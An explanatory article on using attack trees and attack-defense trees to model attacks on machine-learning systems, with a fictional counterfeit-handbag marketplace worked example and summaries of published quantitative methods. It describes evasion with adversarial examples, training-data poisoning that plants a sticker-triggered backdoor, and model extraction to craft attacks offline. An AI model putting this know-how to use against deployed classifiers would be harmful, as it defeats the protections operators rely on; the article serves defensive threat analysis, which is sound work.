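# Attack trees and attack-defense trees for machine learning systems

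## How attack trees work and which attacks on machine learning they describe

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The root, at the top, is the attacker's goal. The branches below split that goal into sub-goals and finally into single steps, called leaves. Each leaf has a number for the step's cost, duration or probability of success, and an analyst uses these numbers to calculate a value for the goal. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) reports that analysts have drawn attack trees for nuclear control systems, smart grids and railways. An attack-defense tree also shows the defender's countermeasures.

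Attack trees suit steps that either work or fail. Attacks on machine-learning models, programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following hand-written rules, seldom have such clear outcomes. Someone who submits altered photographs to an image classifier may fool it with 40 out of 100. Entering 0.4 on that leaf of the tree describes an attacker with a single try, but an attacker who can submit fifty photographs and needs only one to get through is far more likely to succeed. Analysts can enter the error rate measured in an experiment, use a coarse score, or replace the single number with a curve that gives the chance of success for each size of the attacker's budget. They can also replace the tree with a different kind of model, such as a Bayesian network, a graph that shows how the probability of each uncertain event depends on others. The choice matters because the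 numbers on the leaves are used to calculate the values higher in the tree.

### Schneier's safe

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, an article for the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal, made the method popular with a tree for opening a physical safe:

```
Open the safe (OR)
 ├─ Pick the lock
 ├─ Learn the combination (OR)
 │   ├─ Find it written down
 │   └─ Get it from the owner (OR)
 │       ├─ Threaten
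 │       ├─ Blackmail
 │       ├─ Bribe
 │       └─ Eavesdrop (AND)
 │           ├─ Listen to the conversation
 │           └─ Get the owner to say the combination
 ├─ Cut the safe open
 └─ Install it badly, so as to open it later
```

An attacker can reach an OR node through any one of its children, but needs all of the children to reach an AND node. For example, learning a lock's combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the attacker must listen to the owner's conversations and the owner must say the combination.

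Schneier first marks every leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In his example, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. He then assigns each leaf a cost. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. If listening in costs $20,000 and getting the owner to say the combination costs $40,000, then eavesdropping, which requires both, costs $60,000.

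If the attacker has no special equipment, the cheapest remaining attack is the bribe, so the goal costs $20,000. Schneier then considers what happens if the employer raises the salary of the person who knows the combination, so that the bribe costs $80,000. The cost of the goal rises only to $60,000, because it is now cheaper to hire thugs and threaten the owner. The raise adds $60,000 to the cost of bribery but only $40,000 to the cost of the goal, so an analyst who looked at bribery alone would overstate the benefit of the raise by half.

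Two of Schneier's cautions matter later for machine learning. First, his figures are illustrations, and he expects the real ones to come from research on the actual safe and to change as attacks get easier. Second, the tree depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone, so the same leaf can need different values for different attackers. An analyst can also use a finished tree as a leaf in a larger one without knowing its details, because the larger tree needs only the value at its root.

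### The rules for working upwards

In Schneier's procedure, the analyst calculates each node's value from its children's values, working from the leaves to the root. The rule at each node depends on the kind of number, or annotation, assigned to the leaves.

| Value wanted at the root | OR node | AND node | Kind of attacker for whom the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | smallest child | sum | knows the prices, takes the cheapest way, pays for every step |
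| Minimum time, steps in sequence | smallest child | sum | does one thing at a time |
| Minimum time, steps in parallel | smallest child | largest child | has the hands to do everything at once |
| Minimum skill | smallest child | largest child | needs to be good enough for the hardest step |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | largest child | product | commits to the single most promising way |
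| Probability that some attack succeeds | 1 minus the product of the failure chances | product | tries every way, with independent results |

A third node type, the sequential AND or SAND node, requires the attacker to complete all its children in a fixed order. Its cost is calculated as for an ordinary AND node. The children's durations add up because they cannot be carried out in parallel.

One of the two probability rows gives the success probability of the most likely attack, and the other gives the probability that an attacker who tries every attack succeeds. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses a tree for obtaining someone's PIN code. The attacker can steal a notebook, with probability 0.07, or attack the encryption in two steps, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The AND node for the encryption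 attack gets 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The maximum rule puts 0.07 at the root because stealing the notebook is more likely to succeed. An attacker who tries both ways succeeds with probability 1 − 0.93 × 0.9905, or about 0.079.

Here the two answers nearly agree, because the second way is almost hopeless. They differ more when an attacker has many options with moderate chances of success. With ten branches of 0.4 each, the maximum rule still gives 0.4, while the other gives 1 − 0.6¹⁰, which is above 0.99. The first figure is right for a burglar who gets one chance before the alarm goes off, and the second for someone who can keep trying at no risk. Real attackers often fall between the two, trying a few ways and dropping the rest when the expected gain no longer covers the cost. Jürgenson and Willemson worked out rules for the attacker's exact expected outcome from several parameters on each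 leaf, but the computation grows exponentially.

Independence matters at both AND and OR nodes. At an AND node, 0.95 × 0.01 is correct if 0.01 is the second step's chance of success once the first has worked, and an analyst who estimates it that way needs no further assumption. At an OR node, the formula that multiplies failure chances assumes that failure on one branch doesn't change the chance of success on the others. If branches fail for a shared reason, adding them raises the attacker's overall chance of success by less than the formula gives.

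### A formal meaning for trees

Two people can draw the same threat differently. For a break-in, one might put "open the door" at the top and three ways of dealing with the lock below it, while the other draws three complete break-ins side by side. Schneier's article leaves open whether these are the same tree. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) settled the question by defining a tree's meaning as the set of attacks it allows, where an attack is a collection of leaves that together reach the goal. Both drawings allow the same three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. The drawings are therefore equivalent, and the branching between the goal and the leaves is a matter of convenience.

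Equivalent trees should get equal values, so the definition gives a test for calculation rules. Mauw and Oostdijk proved that equivalent trees do get equal values if the order and grouping of the children make no difference and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The rules for minimum cost pass this test, since a + min(b, c) always equals min(a + b, a + c).

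Their counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack, which can differ between two drawings of the same building's attack tree. To stop one attack, the defender need only block the step that is cheapest to block. To stop all of them, the defender adds up these costs, so AND nodes take the minimum and OR nodes the sum. If a bolt on the door costs $500 and protection against key theft, forcing and picking costs $200 each, the first drawing gives the smaller of $500 and $200 + $200 + $200, which is $500. The second gives $200 + $200 + $200, which is $600.

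The probability that some attack succeeds fails the same test. Suppose a goal needs step A and either B or C, and each step has a 0.5 probability of success. The goal's probability is then 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the tree is redrawn as "A and B, or A and C", the formula gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44, because it treats the two appearances of A as separate tries. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues therefore exclude this measure from the class that the general theorem covers. An analyst can still calculate it from the bottom up, but must correctly subtract the overlap between branches, which is easy only when no step appears twice.

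Steps shared by two branches also make the minimum cost harder to compute. In an example from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a secured door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge for $100 opens both. The bottom-up rule gives min(30, 100) + min(100, 80) = $110, although the badge alone is enough. The rule is wrong here because it chooses the cheapest child at each OR node separately. If each badge works only once, $110 is correct. The tree doesn't show which case applies, so the analyst has to decide and then use a method that keeps track of repeated steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues provide one and prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such tree. The bottom-up rule still works for minimum skill, because counting the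 same step twice does not change a maximum.

### Adding the defender

Schneier could represent a countermeasure only by changing the number on a leaf. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues gave countermeasures their own nodes in *Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), after presenting a preliminary version, *Foundations of Attack–Defense Trees*, at a 2010 workshop. Any node can have one child of the opposite type that counters it. A countermeasure can have sub-goals, and the attacker can counter it in turn. The root can also be a defender's goal, such as keeping customer data confidential, with the attacks below it.

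A small piece of a tree from Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, has all three layers:

```
ATTACK   Steal login details by exploiting a software flaw
  └─ DEFENCE   Install software updates regularly
       └─ ATTACK   Hijack DNS, so that the updates do not arrive
```

DNS translates internet names into addresses. Hijacking it belongs in the tree because it disables the updates that defend against the exploit, although it steals no login details. In logical terms, the exploit succeeds if the attacker carries it out and updates are not running undisturbed.

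Kordy and colleagues show how to calculate the minimum cost of an attack from an attack-defense tree. In their example, an attack needs two steps, which cost 5 and 7. The defender has a countermeasure, which the attacker can undo for 6. They give the countermeasure an infinite cost because the attacker cannot buy the defender's cooperation. The minimum of 6 and infinity is 6, so the attack costs at least 5 + 7 + 6 = 18. If the attacker could not undo the countermeasure, the total would be infinite, meaning the attack would be impossible.

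The paper's own illustration can lead an analyst to overestimate the attacker's cost. Attackers guessed passwords from dictionaries, so system owners required strong passwords. Users then wrote their passwords on notes or reused them elsewhere, and both habits made new attacks possible. If "find the note" is drawn as a counter to the defence, its cost is added to that of the dictionary attack. But an attacker who has found the note doesn't need a dictionary, so a cost estimate should treat finding the note as an alternative to the dictionary attack, rather than follow the historical sequence in the drawing.

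Copae and colleagues also assign costs to defences. Their analysis produces a Pareto front, the set of options in which neither side of a trade-off can improve without worsening the other. Here, the front gives the highest cost that the defender can force on the attacker for each defence budget. In all these trees, an active defence that the attacker has not countered blocks an attack completely. That is a fair approximation for a patched software flaw, but defences for machine-learning models more often reduce an attack's success rate, say from 60% to 20%, and an on-off node cannot represent the remaining 20%.

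### Evasion, poisoning and model extraction

A trained model consists of parameters, often millions of numbers, that a training procedure has adjusted on example data until the model's answers are mostly right. An attacker can target the answers, the data or the model itself. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts the known attacks on AI systems into eleven types by technique, including evasion, data poisoning and model extraction. It contrasts this with the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, which sorts by type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, so one technique can appear under several entries. An attack tree needs both kinds of sorting, with an objective at the root and techniques further down.

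Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it pass. Some attackers need a particular wrong answer, such as a face-recognition system identifying them as one specific employee, and this is harder than causing just any mistake. An attack on a single input either works or fails, but experimenters run it on a whole set of test inputs and report the attack success rate, the share of cases in which it worked. Some inputs lie so close to the model's boundary between two answers that a tiny change is enough, while on others the attack fails. The rate also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong before any attack and 450 wrong under attack. The error rate under attack is 45%. If the 50 are among the 450 and the experimenter counts only images that the classifier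 got right before the attack, the success rate is 400 out of 950, or 42%.

The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known cases, a person sees no difference between the original picture and the altered one. Experimenters therefore limit the size of the change in advance. For images, a common limit lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. A looser limit raises the success rate, so analysts need to know the limit to interpret the rate. Outside the laboratory, the limit is that the altered input must stay useful to the attacker. A malicious program that slips past a virus scanner must still run, and a sticker on a road sign must still work when a camera sees it from another angle or in the rain. An attack can therefore fail even when the model misjudges the input.

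Poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Poisoning attacks have different goals, and success is measured differently for each. An attacker who wants to ruin the model looks for a drop in its accuracy. A fall from 95% to 93% may go unnoticed, while a fall to 60% makes the model useless. An attacker who plants a backdoor teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture, and to behave normally otherwise. Success is then measured by the share of marked inputs that get the attacker's answer and by the accuracy on unmarked inputs, since a model that has visibly deteriorated may never be deployed. Another attacker may want an error on one particular input. Because training involves chance, the same poisoned data can cause that error in one training run and not in the next, so the result isn't a simple yes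 or no. In every case, the result varies with the share of the data the attacker controls.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its answers to queries. To build a copy, the attacker trains a new model on the queries and answers. It is hard to say exactly when extraction has succeeded. One can measure how often the copy agrees with the original, or how well it does the task, and both usually improve with more queries. Whether 90% agreement is enough depends on the use. A competitor who wants to sell the copy needs it to do the task well, while an attacker who wants to practice evasion on it may need only a rough copy. For parameter recovery, success depends on how many parameters the attacker has found and how precisely. To assign a probability to this leaf, an analyst must first choose a threshold, say 90% agreement within 100,000 queries,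 and should report it with the probability.

All three attacks depend on what access the attacker has. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, above all its parameters, and can calculate in which direction to change each pixel of an image to push the model towards a mistake. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, which may be a confidence score for each possible label or just the label, and has to find useful changes by trial and error. This takes queries, which cost money and may attract attention. Two leaves labelled "evade the classifier" can therefore need very different numbers, and NIST's taxonomy lists black-box evasion separately. A black-box attacker can also use white-box methods by extracting a copy of the model, preparing adversarial examples on the copy and submitting them to the original. Some of these examples will also work on the original, and the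 analyst has to find out what share.

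## Drawing trees for evasion, poisoning and model extraction

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to keep out counterfeit handbags. Sellers upload photos, and the classifier blocks every listing it labels as fake. A blocked seller can appeal to a human reviewer, who can release the listing. Users can report that the classifier blocked a genuine item, and the marketplace adds these reports to the data it uses to retrain the classifier each month. The attacker sells counterfeits, has an ordinary account and sees only whether the classifier accepts or blocks a photo. The marketplace and all the values in its tree are fictional.

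The attacker's goal, at the root, is that the marketplace accepts a counterfeit listing. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014), a paper on threat modelling, describes how to work down from there. The analyst lists the goals that would achieve the attacker's objective, then the methods for each goal and the logical relations between them, and stops at basic operations within the attacker's abilities. Here, a fake can get through because the classifier misjudges the photo, because poisoned training data has changed what the classifier accepts, or because a person overrides it. A seller who wants the classifier to misjudge a photo can try altered photos on the live filter, or can first build a copy model and prepare the photos on it. That makes four routes:

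```
The marketplace accepts a counterfeit listing (OR)
 │                                        (invented values) cost   one try
 ├─ A. Try an altered photo on the live filter               $2     0.05
 ├─ B. Use a copy model (SAND)
 │   ├─ Build a copy that is good enough                 $3,000     0.6
 │   └─ Post a photo prepared on it, which passes            $0     0.3
 ├─ C. File false user reports that enter retraining     $1,500     0.2
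 └─ D. Bribe a reviewer                                  $5,000     0.5
```

The stopping rule works better for burglary than for machine learning. Any seller with $3,000 can train a copy model, but whether the copy is close enough to the original depends on the training run and the answers the seller has collected. A leaf in a machine-learning tree therefore usually combines an action that has a cost with an outcome that has a probability. The analyst has to include the outcome in the label, which for the copy model means stating how closely it must match the original.

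An analyst could split the false-report leaf into two steps. The reports must get past the marketplace's checks, say with probability 0.5, and the retrained classifier must then accept the seller's handbags, say with probability 0.4. The product is still 0.2, so the root's probability doesn't change. Splitting a leaf is useful when someone can estimate the probability of each step, or when a defence works on only one of them. The marketplace can estimate the first probability by filing false reports of its own. To estimate the second, it would have to retrain the classifier on poisoned data several times and see how often it accepts the handbags.

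### One try on each route

Using the copy is a SAND node, because the seller needs the copy before preparing photos on it. Its probability is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, where 0.3 must be the pass rate for photos prepared on a good copy. The tree counts a bad copy as a failure, although photos prepared on one would occasionally pass. If they passed as often as photos altered without a copy, at 0.05, the route's probability would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2. An experimenter who averaged the pass rate over many trained copies, good and bad, would get this 0.2 directly. Multiplying it by 0.6 would give 0.12 and count the bad copies twice.

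| Value at the root | Result | Attack behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost | $2 | one altered photo |
| Probability of the likeliest single route | 0.5 | the bribe |
| Probability that at least one route succeeds | 1 − 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.69 | all four routes, tried once each and independently, for $9,502 |

Each result belongs to a different attack, so a manager who combined the first two and reported an even chance of success for $2 would be wrong. The $2 attack has a 0.05 probability of success, and the attack with a 0.5 probability costs $5,000.

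With these numbers, a seller who gets one try has no reason to build a copy, because false reports cost half as much and work slightly more often. A copy becomes worthwhile through reuse, since the seller can pay the $3,000 once and then prepare photos for a hundred handbags. But those attempts are not independent, because a bad copy spoils all of them. The seller can also post another altered photo for $2, so 0.05 applies only to the first attempt. Successful false reports may help every similar handbag until the marketplace cleans its data and retrains.

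The values also depend on who is attacking, as they do in Schneier's example of the safe. For a seller who refuses to bribe anyone, the best of the three remaining routes has a 0.2 chance of success, and the three together have a chance of about 0.38.

### Extraction as a goal and as a step

In the counterfeiter's tree, building a copy is a step towards evasion. A rival marketplace may want the classifier for itself, and its tree has extraction at the root:

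```
A rival has a working copy of the classifier (OR)
 ├─ Train a copy on the filter's answers
 ├─ Take the model file from a server
 └─ Pay an employee for the model file
```

Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling*, a guidance page for companies that run such systems, mentions that adversaries can either use a recreated model offline to craft evasion attacks or use it as it is. The rival needs a closer copy than the counterfeiter does, so the 0.6 chance of success in the counterfeiter's tree doesn't apply to the rival, whose chance might be only 0.1 for the same $3,000. The rival's tree can serve as a leaf in the counterfeiter's tree only if both define success in the same way.

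The counterfeiter could also use the rival's other two branches and steal the model file instead of training a copy. The analyst has to draw theft and imitation as separate routes, each with its own final step, because photos prepared on the stolen original would pass far more often than photos prepared on an imitation, perhaps with probability 0.9 instead of 0.3. If an OR node with both options below it replaced the leaf "build a copy", the two routes would share a final step, and its single probability would be wrong for at least one of them.

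### Conventional steps beside statistical ones

The bribe and the theft require no knowledge of machine learning, yet they achieve the same goals as evasion and extraction. *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) groups such attacks together by the damage they cause. Under leakage of information about a trained model, it lists model extraction next to ordinary model theft. Under malfunction of a machine-learning component, it lists evasion and poisoning next to conventional attacks on the software and hardware that run the component. Each kind of damage can be the root of a tree, with machine-learning attacks and conventional attacks as branches of an OR node. The survey lists the conventional threats but treats them as out of scope, so an analyst who copied only the machine-learning attacks would omit the bribe from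 the marketplace tree.

Conventional and statistical steps can also depend on each other. In *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, Jaal (2024) argues that attacks specific to machine learning need some conventional attack beforehand. In a tree, every evasion or poisoning leaf would then follow a conventional attack under a SAND node. That may hold for the healthcare system Jaal studies, which develops its model in-house. It does not hold for the marketplace, where an attacker needs only an ordinary seller account to try altered photos. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) also describe black-box attackers who query a model's public interface as legitimate users.

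Poisoning needs a conventional step more often, because the attacker has to reach the training data. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering, that two members of Microsoft's security team devised in 1999. The slides *STRIDE AI* adapt it to AI systems and include a tree for tampering with a stream of training data. The branch for injecting false data items leads to unauthenticated connections and stolen credentials, which all concern access. A poisoning tree also needs a separate leaf for whether the model then learns what the attacker wants, like the leaf with the value 0.4 for the retrained classifier in the marketplace.

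Kawamoto and colleagues point out that a backdoor requires malicious acts both while developers build the system and while it operates. The counterfeiter might file reports that teach the classifier to accept any photo with a small sticker in one corner, and later post fakes with that sticker. These two steps form a SAND node. They may be months apart, and a defence against either one stops the attack.

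Numbers from the two kinds of step are not equally reliable. The marketplace can estimate the 0.05 for altered photos by trying a thousand of them on its own filter, but it can't bribe a thousand reviewers, so the 0.5 is a judgement. That judgement has more effect on the one-try figure at the root, so measuring the classifier more precisely adds little while the bribe stays uncertain. If the measured rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the chance that at least one of the four routes succeeds rises only from 0.69 to 0.70. If the guess for the bribe moves between 0.3 and 0.7, that chance ranges from 0.56 to 0.81. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a healthcare case study, concludes that researchers have yet to study thoroughly how to consider adversarial and conventional attacks together early in a system's development.

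### Steps that two routes share

The seller can't send thousands of photos to the filter, or file hundreds of reports, from one account. Suppose the copy and the false reports require the same fifty old seller accounts, which cost $1,000, and the $3,000 and the $1,500 each include this sum. Adding the two routes gives $4,500, but a seller who takes both pays only $3,500. The accounts are a shared step, like the forged badge in the turnstile example, but here the step is hidden inside two leaves, and the analyst has to split them to find it.

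If the step "get fifty accounts" is drawn only once, it has two parents, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph (DAG) instead of a tree. In a DAG, branches may rejoin, but no path leads back to its start. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022), a paper on defences that keep changing the system under attack, extends attack trees to DAGs with a single root. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, finds that all the graph-based methods it covers refer back to attack trees, except those that use Bayesian inference.

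Sharing the accounts also lowers the probability of success. Suppose the accounts stay open with probability 0.8, and the values of 0.18 for the copy route and 0.2 for the reports already include this factor. If the accounts stay open, the copy route works with probability 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225 and the reports with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Overall, at least one route works with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.775 × 0.75), or about 0.335. The formula for independent routes gives 1 − 0.82 × 0.8, or about 0.344. Sharing therefore lowers the price by more than a fifth but the probability by only about one percentage point. It makes a large difference to the defender, however, who can hinder both routes by closing the accounts.

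### Catalogues as a source of leaves

An analyst who thinks up the routes alone will miss some. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) criticises an example tree for its hidden or subjective assumptions about the attacker and the system, which make it impossible to tell how well the tree captures the relevant attacks. The marketplace tree makes such assumptions too, for example that user reports reach the training data and that a reviewer can overrule the filter. Some researchers avoid the problem by writing a formal description of the system and using a model checker, a program that explores every state the description allows, to find the attacks. This is much harder for a photo filter, because the description would have to specify which altered photos pass.

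Analysts can also take leaves from a catalogue of known attacks. MITRE ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, links attacks on AI systems to documented cases and sorts them into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the methods). Kiribuchi and colleagues match their own attack types to ATLAS techniques, and their table supplies most of the marketplace tree. Trying altered photos combines "Craft Adversarial Data" and "Evade ML Model". The copy route adds "Extract ML Model" before these, and the false reports fall under "Poison Training Data". The bribe fits none of the eleven attack types in the guide.

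Some entries name effects and others name steps, so an analyst can't copy them all into the leaves of a tree. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues list "Erode ML Model Integrity" under both evasion and data poisoning. That entry names an effect and belongs near the root, while "Craft Adversarial Data" is a step near the bottom.

Catalogues also have gaps. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe five attacks that they did not find in ATLAS, including property inference, which reveals general facts about the training data, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats, 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. It reports several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including model stealing against commercial language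 models. Yet Kiribuchi and colleagues matched model extraction to an ATLAS technique the same year. Both findings can be right if ATLAS lists the general technique but not the particular method. Whether a catalogue is complete therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the leaves. Foundjem and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to extract threats from more than 300 articles, so an analyst should check an entry against the original article before relying on it.

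A list of techniques doesn't show which steps an attacker needs together and which are alternatives. Tidjon and Khomh recovered part of this structure by examining the order of techniques in 89 attack scenarios, 15 of them from ATLAS. A recurring sequence is a candidate for a SAND node. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) has a table of the access and knowledge each technique requires. The table separates extraction through queries from extraction by someone who already has access to the system, and white-box from black-box poisoning. Each requirement can become a child of an AND node, next to the technique itself.

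None of these lists gives the chance that a technique works. Counting the scenarios in which a technique appears is not a reliable way to estimate it, because incident records cover only the attacks that someone noticed and reported, and they seldom include the number of failed attempts.

### Trees in published work

Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, drew attack trees for a whole machine-learning pipeline, from data collection through training to prediction and retraining. They began with five security objectives: protecting the raw data, protecting the features extracted from it, protecting the trained model, preventing a biased model, and preventing misuse of the system. They then mapped the attack surface (the points along the pipeline where an attacker can reach the system) and drew trees of attacks against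 the objectives. Finally, they used the trees to choose defences for each phase.

Organising trees by security objective can split an attack in two. In the marketplace example, building the copy violates the confidentiality of the trained model, while posting a photo prepared on the copy is closer to misuse of the system. An analyst who draws a separate tree for each objective has to connect these steps, or the trees won't show the route from extraction to evasion. Xiong and colleagues present their trees as a high-level view of a generic system, from which a development team can derive concrete attack scenarios. They also suggest that future models include simpler attacks on the implementation, such as tainted open-source models. They mention no costs or probabilities when explaining the trees, although their survey reviews several ways to measure how well a model withstands attack.

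Trees with numbers for poisoning and extraction are rare. Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues come closest in *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (2024), which models violations of a machine-learning system's confidentiality, integrity, availability and privacy, and treats the risk at each node as a main factor in the attack's overall risk. A risk value usually combines an attack's likelihood with the harm it does, so an analyst can't multiply such values at an AND node as if they were probabilities.

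The effort needed to measure attacks probably explains some of the shortage. A researcher can test thousands of altered photos on one trained model in an afternoon, but each trial of a poisoning attack may require a new training run, and each trial of an extraction attack may require a new copy of the model. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi, 2023) proposes a quantitative tree with separate nodes for machine-learning and conventional attacks, and a three-step procedure for building it from the literature.

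## The case for measured error rates as leaf probabilities

The most direct way to assign a probability to an evasion leaf is to run the attack against the model and use the model's measured error rate. Yamaguchi and Toshiaki Aoki, of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, developed this idea in December 2023, with rules for the whole tree and experiments on three classifiers. Their proposal was an early one, and nobody seems to have published a direct extension of their tree since.

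The main argument for measuring error rates is that a classifier's operator can attack the same model that will go into service, using the same code an attacker would use. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library, contains many of the published attacks. The operator can repeat the test after every change to the model, and someone else can check the result.

Measurements can also contradict expectations. Adversarial training, a standard defence in which developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them, made one of the attacks in Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiment more successful. An expert relying on judgement would probably have lowered the probability of every evasion leaf after adversarial training.

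In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) argues that for models with a fixed set of possible answers, the attack success rate is a consistent estimator of vulnerability, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of test cases grows. The result holds only for a fixed family of attacks, so more test cases won't reveal a stronger attack that the tester left out.

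Morikawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2019) designed an earlier tree of this kind in *敵対的機械学習のための脅威分析手法の提案* (roughly, "A proposal for a threat analysis method for adversarial machine learning"). It was meant for estimating how likely attacks on machine learning are, including attacks that go through a copy model. They restricted it to attacks specific to machine learning so that developers without security expertise could estimate the risks within a few hours. Yamaguchi and Aoki also included conventional steps and took the machine-learning values from experiments.

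### From a list of methods to a tree

Yamaguchi and Aoki use two kinds of leaf because different attack steps need different evidence. A method leaf stands for one way of making adversarial examples, and its probability is an error rate measured in an experiment. A conventional leaf stands for a step such as getting access to the model or putting stickers on a road sign. Its probability comes from past data, such as annual crime reports, or from another attack tree below it.

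The analyst begins by collecting methods for making adversarial examples from research papers, because these methods had no public catalogue like CVE, which lists ordinary software vulnerabilities. The analyst then arranges them in a matrix. Each row is a method, and the columns record four attributes: whether the altered input is digital or physical, whether the change works on one input or many, whether the method computes the change in one step or refines it over several, and what the attacker must know about the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, alters digital images one at a time, in a single step, with full knowledge of the model.

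The analyst then describes attack scenarios until every method in the matrix belongs to one. Each scenario combines a set of attributes with the conventional steps the attack requires and the methods that fit. In the sticker scenario, the attacker learns about the model, computes a sticker pattern for a particular road sign, and puts the stickers on the sign. Two methods can produce such a pattern. A method that works only on digital files does not belong in this scenario, however high its error rate.

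A fixed pattern turns each scenario into a branch. The attack's goal is the root, the four attributes form the next four levels, and the scenario hangs below them with a list of methods and a list of conventional steps. Scenarios with the same attributes share the upper part of the branch. In the worked example in the paper, simplified here to two routes, the values look like this:

```
Evasion attack
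 ├─ Query the live model
 │   └─ Scenario                                   0.0225
 │       ├─ Methods (best one)                     0.45
 │       │   ├─ SimBA            0.5 × 0.9         0.45     700 queries
 │       │   └─ Boundary Attack  0.4 × 0.9         0.36   1,300 queries
 │       └─ Conventional steps (all)               0.05
 │           └─ Get access to the model            0.05
 └─ Use a copy model
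     └─ Scenario                                   0.000216
         ├─ Methods (best one)                     0.54
         │   ├─ FGSM             0.4 × 0.9         0.36
         │   └─ DeepFool         0.6 × 0.9         0.54
         └─ Conventional steps (all)               0.0004   500 queries
             └─ Get access, learn about the model, collect a public dataset
```

SimBA and Boundary Attack both alter an image bit by bit and watch how the model responds. In each method leaf, the first factor is the error rate and the second is a value for ease of use, which is higher for a method in a library than for experimental code that the attacker has to adapt. Each node carries a probability and a number of queries, with the following rules:

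| Node | Probability | Minimum number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Method leaf | error rate × ease of use | queries the method needs |
| List of methods | largest child | smallest child |
| Conventional leaf | assigned by the analyst | queries the step needs |
| List of conventional steps | product | sum |
| Scenario | methods × conventional steps | methods + conventional steps |
| Attribute nodes and root | sum of weight × child | smallest child |

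The weights stand for how often attackers take each branch. With the rules put together, the probability at the root is

P = Σ W × max(e × u) × p₁ × p₂ × …

where the sum runs over the scenarios. W is the product of the weights on the path from the root to the scenario, e and u are a method's error rate and ease of use, and each p is the probability of a conventional step. Only e comes from an experiment.

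The query count excludes white-box attacks, which need no queries. It is useful for setting a query limit, but the attack that needs the fewest queries may not be the most likely to succeed, just as the cheapest attack in the marketplace tree may not be. In the example, the copy route needs 500 queries and the query route needs 700, but the query route is about a hundred times more likely to succeed. Those 700 queries produce only one altered image, though, while the attacker can reuse the copy.

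### Three image classifiers

Yamaguchi and Aoki trained classifiers for road signs, pneumonia on chest X-rays, and items of clothing. They ran 13 attack methods, 11 from ART and two they had programmed, on a test set of 50 images, with a fixed limit on the size of the changes. They assumed the other values in the trees. They gave each conventional step a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and set ease of use at 0.9 for methods in ART and 0.7 for the others. Where all three kinds of access were possible, they weighted white-box attacks at 0.1, copy models at 0.3, and queries to the live model at 0.6.

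| | Road signs | Pneumonia | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Nodes | 68 | 77 | 58 |
| Method leaves | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Conventional leaves | 23 | 28 | 18 |
| Probability at the root | 5.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| Minimum number of queries | 215 | 10 | 50 |

In the experiment, the procedure worked for three image classifiers and produced trees of a manageable size. Tests on other kinds of model, such as malware detectors and speech recognizers, were left for future work.

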